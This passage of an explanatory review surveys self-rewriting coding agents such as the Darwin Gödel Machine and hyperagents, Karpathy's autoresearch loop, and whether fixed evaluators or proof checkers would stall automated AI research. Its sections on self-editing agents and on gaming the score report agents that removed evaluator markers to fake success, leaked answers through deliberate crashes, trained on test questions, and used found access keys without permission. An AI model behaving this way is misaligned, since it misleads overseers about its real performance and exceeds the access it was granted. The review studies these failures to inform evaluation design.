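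They built a world called Chromaria to meet all four. Its creatures have coloured bodies, and each must find a place to settle where the surrounding colours match its own. Once settled, a creature can reproduce, and its body becomes part of the landscape, where its colours may match those of later creatures.

Soros and Stanley compared the full world with versions that broke a condition, for instance by letting creatures reproduce without a proper match. Unlike the full world, the altered versions did not keep producing new, viable types. This supports the view that a minimum standard can help sustain novelty, even though it restricts which creatures can reproduce. POET's filter for new courses relies on a similar idea.

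These tests show which conditions Chromaria needs, but other worlds may not need the same ones. The tests also don't show that the four conditions are enough, since colour matching offers a limited range of things to discover. The condition about unlimited complexity is particularly hard to test. Researchers can impose a low limit and watch evolution stop, but no finite run can confirm that evolution would continue indefinitely without a limit.

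## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

The variation operators in the searches described so far mostly changed code without using any information about its purpose. A language model trained on code can replace these operators. The search gives the model a program, often with its test results, and prompts it for a better version. Researchers have recently applied this method to AI agents, programs that let a language model use tools to carry out tasks. The agents edit their own code, and their scores on programming tests have risen quickly, though few runs have gone beyond a hundred rewrites.

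### Edits informed by knowledge of code

In the genetic programming example, only 3 of the 25 possible crossovers corrected the program (*x* × *x*) + 1. A programmer would notice that its answers for *x* = 1, 2 and 3 were too low by 1, 2 and 3, and would add *x*. A language model can often make the same inference. It has also learned from human-written code which changes are likely to leave a program working.

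Evolution through Large Models, a 2022 method, used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators", in the words of *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). These models edited Python programs that built simulated walking robots, and a physics simulator scored each robot by how far it travelled. The search produced hundreds of thousands of programs that built working robots.

Google DeepMind used the same approach in mathematics. In 2023 its FunSearch system evolved programs that built large sets of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The evaluator checked each set and counted its points. The best set had 512 points, and the previous record was 496. In 2025 FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Its evaluator checked that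 the procedure gave the right product and counted the multiplications.

These three systems improved their candidates but did not rewrite themselves.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

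Their system starts with one simple coding agent. The agent's code connects a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring.
2. Have a second language model, o1, read the log of a task that the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
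3. Have the parent write the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the search is nearly three times as likely to choose the weaker agent. No agent's chance ever falls to zero unless it has a perfect score.

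Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and Polyglot of smaller exercises in several programming languages. Across 80 rewrites, the best SWE-bench score climbed from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best score started at 14.0% and reached 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%, so part of the apparent improvement came from luck or from fitting the selected tasks.

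Many of the useful changes were ordinary software engineering. The agents became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace one passage without rewriting the rest. They also began checking whether an attempted solution had changed any source code, and retrying if it hadn't.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Scores were still improving late in the run. The best agent's line of descent included a drop in score at iteration 56, so that agent appeared in the last 24 iterations. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

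The gains carried over unevenly to other language models and benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original's score. But the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. When Zhang and colleagues gave it either of two other language models, it beat the original on Polyglot by little more than one point, or about three tasks out of 225.

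A separate experiment aimed to stop the language model from making up the output of tools it had not used. One agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect made-up output. Eurisko's H59 had also raised its rating without doing useful work.

The agents could edit their tools, prompts and workflow, but the underlying language models, the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents were fixed. Zhang and colleagues thought that letting the system also evolve its search procedure might take exponentially more computing power for the same gains. Attempts to evolve the operators in genetic programming had a similar problem.

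### What self-editing and the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the system. One used the original agent to make every edit. Another always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. A third kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent.

| Version | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
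| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with a fixed editor improved early and then quickly slowed. The version without an archive barely improved from the start, because each bad edit became the basis for the next one. As in Avida, the path to the best result included steps that lowered the score, in this case two.

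The Polyglot results are more convincing than the SWE-bench results, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. For SWE-bench, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) used the public logs to simulate the search. Ninety per cent of simulated runs of the full system had a best score between 37% and 65%. The fixed editor's 39% is within that range, so a single run of each version can't show that self-editing caused the difference.

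Self-editing might have helped by keeping the editor able to modify the agents without breaking them as they changed. In the SWE-bench logs, 49% of the full system's attempts produced a working agent, against 33% with the original agent as a fixed editor. The full system's success rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the fixed editor's fell from 42% to 23%.

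Even a failure rate of about half is better than that of Lenat's early attempts to edit large blocks of Lisp, which nearly always produced a useless rule. But if 43% of a system's edits already work, raising that rate can multiply the number of working edits by at most about 2.3.

### Do the failures direct the edits?

The Darwin Gödel Machine usually starts each edit from the log of a failed task. Rong He tested whether it improves by learning from its mistakes, using an idea from a 1943 experiment in which Luria and Delbrück asked whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

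The system picks the failed task at random from all the parent's failures. Suppose a parent fails ten tasks and its offspring solves two of them. If the log had no influence on which tasks the edit fixed, the selected task has a 20% chance of being one of the two. The chance should be higher if the log guided the edit towards that failure.

Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the selected task 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The success rate was 8.3% on selected tasks and 11.6% on the parent's other failures. The difference could be due to chance, but a large benefit from the feedback is unlikely, because the test would have detected a ten-point increase in the success rate 96% of the time.

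The logs may still have been useful. o1 was instructed to suggest improvements that weren't specific to one task, and the agent that wrote the code received only the suggestion. A better editing tool might help equally with every failure, and the test would then show no special benefit for the selected one. Three different failures early in the SWE-bench run led to the same suggestion, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

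Most edits also had little net effect. A typical one fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, and the average change in score was 1.1 points. The average change fell by about two points over ten generations, which suggests that good edits were becoming harder to find. In Rong He's simulation, edits had an average effect of zero, but some were better than others and the search could select among them. The simulation's median best score was 51%, close to the real system's 50%. Rong He set the simulation's parameters from the same runs, so the match shows only that selection among undirected edits could have produced the result.

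Controlled experiments with small language models showed that the test can detect directed edits. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered questions by following written instructions. After an error, it saw the question and the correct answer and revised the instructions. Of 27 revisions, 14 fixed the question shown, against an expected 7.6. But the revisions lowered the overall score by 19 points on average. Many had changed a line about the length and format of answers, and looser scoring recovered about half of the loss. When Rong He planted faulty rules in the instructions, the revisions raised the score by an average of 5.4 points.

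A second experiment kept the question the same but varied which error the model saw. Qwen was 20 percentage points more likely to correct its answer when it saw its own error on that question than when it saw an error on a similar question. For another model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance.

Revisions that corrected the answer to the question shown often didn't help with new ones. After eight rounds of revision, Qwen's score on unseen questions rose by about 14 points when the instructions contained a planted fault, but hardly changed when they didn't. Feedback helped most when many errors had one correctable cause. An agent that starts with poor tools has several problems of this kind, which may explain why agents that start out simple improve so quickly.

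### Choosing better parents and sharing what they learn

The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to select high-scoring agents as parents, but an agent that solves tasks well may not produce good offspring. In Rong He's analysis, edits to better agents did not bring larger gains. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore evaluates an agent by its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system combines the performance of the agent's entire clade, which is the agent and all its descendants.

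For example, agent A might solve 45% of tasks while its descendants average 35%, and agent B might solve 40% while its descendants average 50%. A search that ranks agents by their own scores would favour A, but this method would favour B. The system's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the search has to estimate the measure from the descendants produced so far, so its estimates are least reliable for the newest agents, which have the fewest.

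*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different weakness, which is that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't use an invention from another branch of the family tree. Weng and colleagues chose two parents at a time, favouring high scores and unusual combinations of solved tasks. Each parent received the records of both parents' edits and failures and produced one new agent. The best agent had eight of the nine most important tool improvements found during the search, while the best agent in a comparison run of the Darwin Gödel Machine had five.

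On SWE-bench, group evolution raised the score from 20.0% to 71.0% with 60 new agents, while the comparison run reached 56.7% with the same number of new agents. On Polyglot, group evolution raised the score from 38.2% to 88.3% with 40 new agents, while the comparison run reached 68.3%. The evolved agents also beat the originals when Weng and colleagues switched them to other GPT and Claude models.

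Progress was fastest in the middle and later parts of the runs, and Weng and colleagues suggest this may be because the archive had become more diverse. However, they also switched to a stronger language model, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run. The comparison runs switched at the same points, so the advantage over them is still informative, but the rise within each run is weaker evidence that self-improvement was speeding up.

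In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) extended the sharing to every agent in the population, including those not chosen as parents. After the search picks a failed task, a language model compares how all the earlier agents handled it and summarises what distinguished success from failure. The search uses this summary to improve the parent. They call this population-centred evolution, and compared it with group evolution using the same starting agent, language models and number of new agents for both.

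| Benchmark | Starting agent | Group evolution | Population-centred evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 52.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Polyglot, 225 tasks | 65.1% | 90.8% | 96.7% |

These scores come from runs of only ten generations with two new agents in each. The starting agent already did slightly better on SWE-bench than the best agent of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, probably in large part because it used a newer language model.

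The population-centred agent's advantage over the group-evolved agent is clearer on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. It solved 160 of 165 Polyglot tasks that the search had never used, while the group-evolved agent solved 149. On 140 unseen SWE-bench tasks, they solved 102 and 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Polyglot agent also outperformed the starting agent when run with each of seven other language models, by more than 25 points on average.

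Comparing agents seems to have mattered more than the extra information. In another Polyglot experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the search a separate summary of each agent's record, with no comparison between agents, and the best agent solved 56 of the 60 search tasks. With different versions of the comparison, the best agents solved 59 or 60. Each setup was run only once, but every version with a comparison was ahead by generation 2.

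In one Polyglot run of twenty generations, an agent solved all 60 search tasks in generation 2, so the fixed evaluator could not measure any further improvement. Group evolution was still improving at generation 13, when it found its best agent, which solved 55.

A perfect score did not mean an agent was perfectly reliable, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. When Yan and colleagues retested the best agent from another Polyglot run, which had also scored 60, it averaged 96% over five attempts. The agents could still have become more consistent, but a search that tests each agent once and stops at 60 can't reward them for it.

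The SWE-bench curves are harder to interpret. In both population-centred runs, the best agent solved 45 of the 60 search tasks. One run reached 45 in generation 2 and never exceeded it, while the other reached it in generation 8. The agents in each run together solved 51 tasks and never solved the other nine, so a single agent that combined all their abilities could have solved six more than the best agent did.

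### Editing the way edits are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine generates improvements using fixed instructions that its designers wrote for coding agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can edit these instructions too. A hyperagent is a single body of code containing two programs, one that does the tasks and one that edits both programs. The system can therefore change how it looks for improvements, what records it keeps and how it uses them.

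This made little difference in coding. Over 80 rewrites, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7%. The benefit was greater on other tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. Each system made 100 rewrites in each of five runs, and these are the median scores on unseen tasks:

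| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The hyperagents did significantly better than the versions without self-editing or an archive. There were five runs of each, so this is stronger evidence than the earlier SWE-bench comparison. Their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so their main advantage was that nobody had to adapt them by hand. The starting score of zero exaggerates how much they improved at judging papers, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format and part of the gain came from fixing that.

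The editing programs had changed too, and now recorded which versions performed best, stored explanations of past failures and read these notes before making further edits. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the new editing programs were better at improving agents in general. They froze editors that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave them 50 attempts to improve an agent that graded solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

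Starting from the same agent, the original editor produced a median gain of zero, while the evolved editor raised the score by 0.620. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the evolved task-solving program without the editor, the gain was 0.100. These results are the most direct evidence in this line of work that a search improved its own method and could use the improvement in a new subject. As with the paper decisions, part of the gain came from correcting the first agent's wrong answer format.

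The advantage did not clearly last. When both the editor and the agent could keep changing for 200 rewrites, runs that started with evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant. The runs with evolved hyperagents improved faster at first, but the runs from scratch nearly caught up.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress naturally gets harder as scores rise, and they do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

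### Model-written programs in Core War

Most of these agents worked on fixed lists of tasks. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which the opponents can change. The programs, called warriors, share a simulated computer's memory, as Tierra's creatures did. Each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. Unlike Tierra's creatures, warriors can overwrite each other's code.

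Each new warrior evolved against all the earlier ones. Keeping old opponents makes it harder for a search to cycle through the same strategies, because a warrior that can no longer beat an old strategy loses points. The warriors became robust against a range of opponents, but separate runs converged on similar behaviour even though each had its own history of opponents.

Core War may have only a few strategies that work well against most opponents, or the language model may have kept producing similar ideas. Repeating the experiment with language models trained on different data would help distinguish these explanations. If the game is the cause, the warriors should behave alike whichever model writes them.

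## Would a fixed evaluator stop automated AI research?

An Avida population stopped evolving new abilities once it could perform all nine tasks on its list, and some recent coding agents have reached perfect scores within a few generations. Automated AI research would stall in the same way only if its evaluators could no longer distinguish better results from worse ones and nobody could replace them. The evaluators in use in 2026 include a model's error on unseen text, benchmark scores, proof checkers and human opinion, and some reach that point much more easily than others.

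### Karpathy's autoresearch

The simplest public example of a research loop is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In it, an AI coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The published version has three main files. The agent edits the first, which contains the model's design and training procedure. The agent must not change the second, which prepares the data and runs the evaluation. A person writes the third, which contains the agent's instructions.

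The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures the validation loss, the model's error on text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it discards it and tries another. One graphics processor runs about 100 experiments overnight.

Autoresearch measures loss in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character of English text:

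loss = −(1/*N*) × [log₂ *p*₁ + … + log₂ *p*_N]

Here *N* is the number of bytes, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the byte that came next. A model that always gave the correct byte a probability of 50% would have a loss of 1, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of about 0.74.

Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that in the best-known run, the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. That is a success rate of just under 3%. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) gives two examples. The agent noticed that the model's attention mechanism was missing a scaling factor and that one set of the model's parameters lacked regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting.

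Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This test matters because a long search will keep some changes by luck. Training is partly random, so the same code gives a slightly different loss each time. Suppose that 700 changes had no effect at all, and that the agent tested each one once and kept any that set a new record. The first change would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of changes kept would be

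1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

Twenty is well above that, and worthless changes would not have made a larger model train faster.

The larger model was also scored by a different evaluator. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the project that autoresearch was tuning, ranks entries by how long they take to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a benchmark score called CORE. The agent had chosen changes that lowered the loss of a smaller model, so those changes carried over to both a new size and a new measure. But the larger model was still tiny by commercial standards and cost only about $48 to train.

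Kahn points out that the agent was improving another model, not itself. Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning AI models. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. The evaluator was much the same in both cases, so the advantage he claimed came from the variation operator.

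Others soon tried the method elsewhere. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on an internal AI model after 37 experiments overnight. According to Willison, Lütke also used a variant to make Liquid, Shopify's template software, 53% faster at reading and displaying templates. Karpathy wrote that agents could do this for "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", but much of AI research has no such metric.

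### When the score reaches its maximum

Systems can quickly get close to the maximum score on a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks. Self-rewriting agents solved a small share of the Polyglot programming tasks in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026, partly because the language models had improved. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another programming benchmark, the company Poetiq used automated search to improve the software around a language model. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, bhavsarpratik's review of recent work, reports that this raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 78.6% to 90.9%. With the same software, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 reached 93.9%, which leaves about six points for any later system to gain.

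A saturated benchmark can become useful again if researchers change what they measure. Matching GPT-2 is no longer an achievement, but nanochat's leaderboard measures how long it takes, so it can still record progress even as further savings get harder to find. The record fell from 3.04 hours in late January 2026 to 2.02 in early March, before autoresearch contributed anything. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects automatically, lists an entry of 1.65 hours from 14 March.

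Validation loss also has a lot of room to fall. It can't reach zero, because nobody can predict every character of a text, but the lowest possible value is unknown. A search restricted to five-minute training runs on one processor will hit a floor sooner, because a model can learn only so much in five minutes. Researchers can lower that floor by allowing longer runs, without changing the evaluator. Longer runs use more computing time, so the search would get slower or more expensive before it ran out of measurable improvements.

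### When the agent games the score

An agent can also raise its score without doing the work. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a 2026 test described by bhavsarpratik, AI systems had a day to build an agent for a set task. One system could not solve its task honestly, so it wrote a program that crashed on purpose and revealed the answers in its error messages. It then submitted those answers.

In PostTrainBench, agents had to improve a language model by training it further. Some trained it on the test questions. Others downloaded a model someone else had already tuned, and one used access keys it had found to generate data without permission. Agents beat human experts on the one subtask with an especially clear measure of success. According to bhavsarpratik, the researchers found that stronger models cheated more often and more subtly.

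Gaming of this kind hides a plateau because the score keeps rising, as it did for Eurisko's H59, while what it is supposed to measure stays the same. A research loop could therefore stall for some time before anyone noticed. The known cases give only a minimum for how often this happens, because they include only those that researchers caught, usually by reading records of what the agents had done.

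Preventing the agent from changing its evaluator helps. The instructions in the published autoresearch forbid the agent to edit the evaluation file, but the documentation describes no technical lock. Even a lock would not be enough if the agent could read the test data and train on it. Designers can hide the final test and repair weaknesses as they find them. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, have released several updates mainly to make its tasks harder to cheat on. An evaluator is no longer fixed if people keep repairing it, but each repair depends on someone noticing how an agent can cheat.

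### When the score stops tracking what researchers want

A search can follow the rules and still improve the wrong thing. For example, of two entries made three days apart on nanochat's leaderboard, the later one had a slightly worse loss (0.74645 against 0.74504) but a better CORE score (0.2602 against 0.2578). An agent selecting on loss alone would have chosen the earlier version, though the differences are tiny and CORE can be noisy, according to nanochat's contribution rules on Mintlify.

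Besides a faster time, the same rules require that a change work for models of different depths and that the code be readable and not "too esoteric or hacky". People make that judgement. They want an improvement that others can build on, which a time in hours doesn't measure.

The gap can be much larger when a loop leaves its test environment. In an internal Anthropic project, AI did research autonomously and, in bhavsarpratik's summary, recovered most of a gap in benchmark performance. The gains did not carry over to Anthropic's production systems, even though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. OpenAI has called its GPT-5.3-Codex model "instrumental in creating itself", which suggests that AI did substantial work but does not show how anyone judged that work.

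Two other recent systems, HarnessX and SIA, reported large gains, but only on the tasks used in the search. HarnessX, which rewrites the software around a language model, improved scores by 14.5% on average. Without a held-out test, nobody can tell how much of this gain would carry over to other tasks. There is better evidence for LIFE-HARNESS, which also rewrites the software around a model. Its designers developed the changes with one small model, and the same changes helped 17 other models without retraining. Many of the original failures were faults such as badly formatted commands, which any model using the same software would have had.

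These results suggest that a score tracks the real goal best when the loop is repairing a specific fault. It's less reliable when the loop has many ways to improve and the test covers only some of them. Karpathy expects large laboratories to let agents tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones. Each stage would be a more realistic test, but the most realistic tests would also take the most compute, so the loop could run them on only a few candidates.

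### Proof checkers and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has an evaluator that should be much harder to exhaust. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules. A benchmark loses its value once AI systems can solve all its problems, but a proof checker works just as well on the next theorem. Checking is also fast, with one recent checker taking about 100 seconds to check Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

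Without a checker, producing proofs can be much easier than verifying them. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems that experts had already solved. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about was wrong.

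By August a newer model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The model then translated the arguments into Lean, according to a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

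On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog.

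OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs, and a mathematician at Cornell told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

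If a proof depends on a wrong sign, Lean catches the mistake, because the next step doesn't follow and the kernel rejects it. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weaker evidence that a checker helps. There was only one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error could easily have landed there by chance.

The kernel checks only the theorem that someone has written in Lean, which may not be the one they meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem:

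for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement but would reject any proof of it. A different mistake could turn a hard theorem into a statement that is trivial to prove.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release, the code did not include the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code included these main theorems, and it plans to add more Lean proofs.

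People still have to read the statements, which can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest part of them. Lean has made verifying the proof much less work, but an expert still has to check that the definitions are right.

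The checker can also have faults. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid proof because of a bug, and an old version of an independent checker accepted it because of a different bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

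Lean now comes with four more proof checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has its own proof that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the software used to build con-leche works properly. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Breitner, who created con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked (2026, *Riemann con leche*). So far, proof checkers have resisted gaming much better than benchmarks for agents have.

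*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection, that a translation into Lean can prove the right theorem by an argument that differs from the written one. It shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the written argument is correct. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, but it matters less to a search that only has to establish whether the theorem is true, as long as the Lean statement is faithful to the theorem.

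### Who judges the new tests?

An evaluator that looks fixed over one run is rarely fixed over a whole research programme, because people can change it. Unlike Avida's programs, which could not add to their own list of tasks, researchers can write a new benchmark when the old one is no longer useful, and AI models can help them. Researchers can also let tests and solutions evolve together, although in some earlier systems this left both sides playing weakly.

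When an AI system writes a new test, another system can check that the answers are correct, but someone still has to decide whether the skill being tested matters. Researchers at OpenAI who had trained a model to solve competition mathematics told Scientific American that the tasks expected of a more general AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* argues from Eurisko's dependence on Lenat that modern agents need reliable evaluation of their own before they can keep improving without people.

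Research taste, the ability to pick problems and approaches that will prove worthwhile, is especially hard to score. The result may not be clear for years, and a laboratory seldom learns what a different choice would have produced. Even in mathematics, a checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI, but warns that translating all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage if done badly.

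Safety is also hard to score because a test can show that a model behaves badly, but passing it shows only that the model behaved well in the situations someone thought to include. If stronger models do get better at gaming tests, their safety scores could improve while their behaviour outside the tests got worse, and adding more tests of the same kind would not fix this.

Where people remain the evaluators, the loop can run only as fast as they can check its results. A specialist who took a week to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years. Many people can share the work, but each subject has few experts, and theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found that even experts had trouble reading most of the papers. Better writing would help, and so would AI reviewers, if people had good reason to trust them.

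Slow judgement doesn't necessarily cause a plateau. Suppose each round of research takes one day of experiments and four days of human review. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, the round shrinks from 5 days to 4.1, so research runs only about 22% faster. Research continues, but most of the speedup in experiments is wasted until review gets faster too.

A fixed evaluator therefore probably won't stop AI systems from making training code faster, reducing loss for a given budget or proving theorems, because the measures for these tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement. It's a more serious limit on improving agents against a particular benchmark, which may stay useful for only a year or so, but laboratories can usually solve this by paying for new tests. It most limits choosing research directions and establishing that a system is safe, because nobody yet has a score for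 either that a loop could follow for long without human correction. If laboratories automate whatever they can measure, those two parts of AI research will probably fall behind the rest.

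## Would automated AI research run out of new ideas?

In the corridor example, novelty search stopped finding new behaviours once its archive was full. A language model that proposes research ideas could run out of new ones for a similar reason. As long as its training and prompt stay the same, it draws every idea from the same probability distribution, so common ideas recur and the chance that the next idea is new can only fall.

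If the model produces idea *i* with probability *pᵢ*, then after *N* independent samples:

- the expected number of different ideas is Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*]
- the chance that the next idea is new is Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*

How fast this chance falls depends on how the model spreads probability across its ideas. Suppose model A has 200 equally likely ideas, while model B has 100 common ideas that make up 90% of its output and 10,000 rare ones that make up the rest.

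| Samples | A: different ideas | A: chance the next is new | B: different ideas | B: chance the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 61% | 70 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 199 | 0.7% | 199 | 9.9% |
| 4,000 | 200 | almost 0 | 492 | 9.6% |

After 1,000 samples the two models have produced the same number of different ideas, but A has nearly run out, while B will keep producing about one new idea per ten samples for a long time. A single count of distinct ideas therefore can't show whether a model is running out. A research loop also doesn't have to sample from fixed probabilities, because a new question, an experimental result or another round of training would change them.

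### Early measurements

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate about 4,000 research ideas and found that only about 200 were distinct. The exact count depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as one. Expert reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the model soon began repeating ideas.

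METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could have run out of ideas early, or they could have had plenty of ideas but learned little from their failures.

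The RE-Bench result is out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since beaten experts on several tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of a GPT-2-sized model.

### Repetition in agents that rewrite themselves

Early on, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced the same suggestion for three different failures. Rong He found that a suggestion resembled the failure that prompted it more than another of the same agent's failures 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The suggestions were therefore fairly generic, as instructed.

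One possible remedy is to bring in ideas from outside. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes gave an agent a goal that its designers had written, such as submitting fewer "empty patches" (attempted solutions that change nothing). All eight working agents made with this goal submitted fewer, by an average of 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for other edits. The outside ideas changed what the agents worked on but did not make the edits more valuable. Edits with a designer's goal raised the overall score by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits based on the system's own suggestions.

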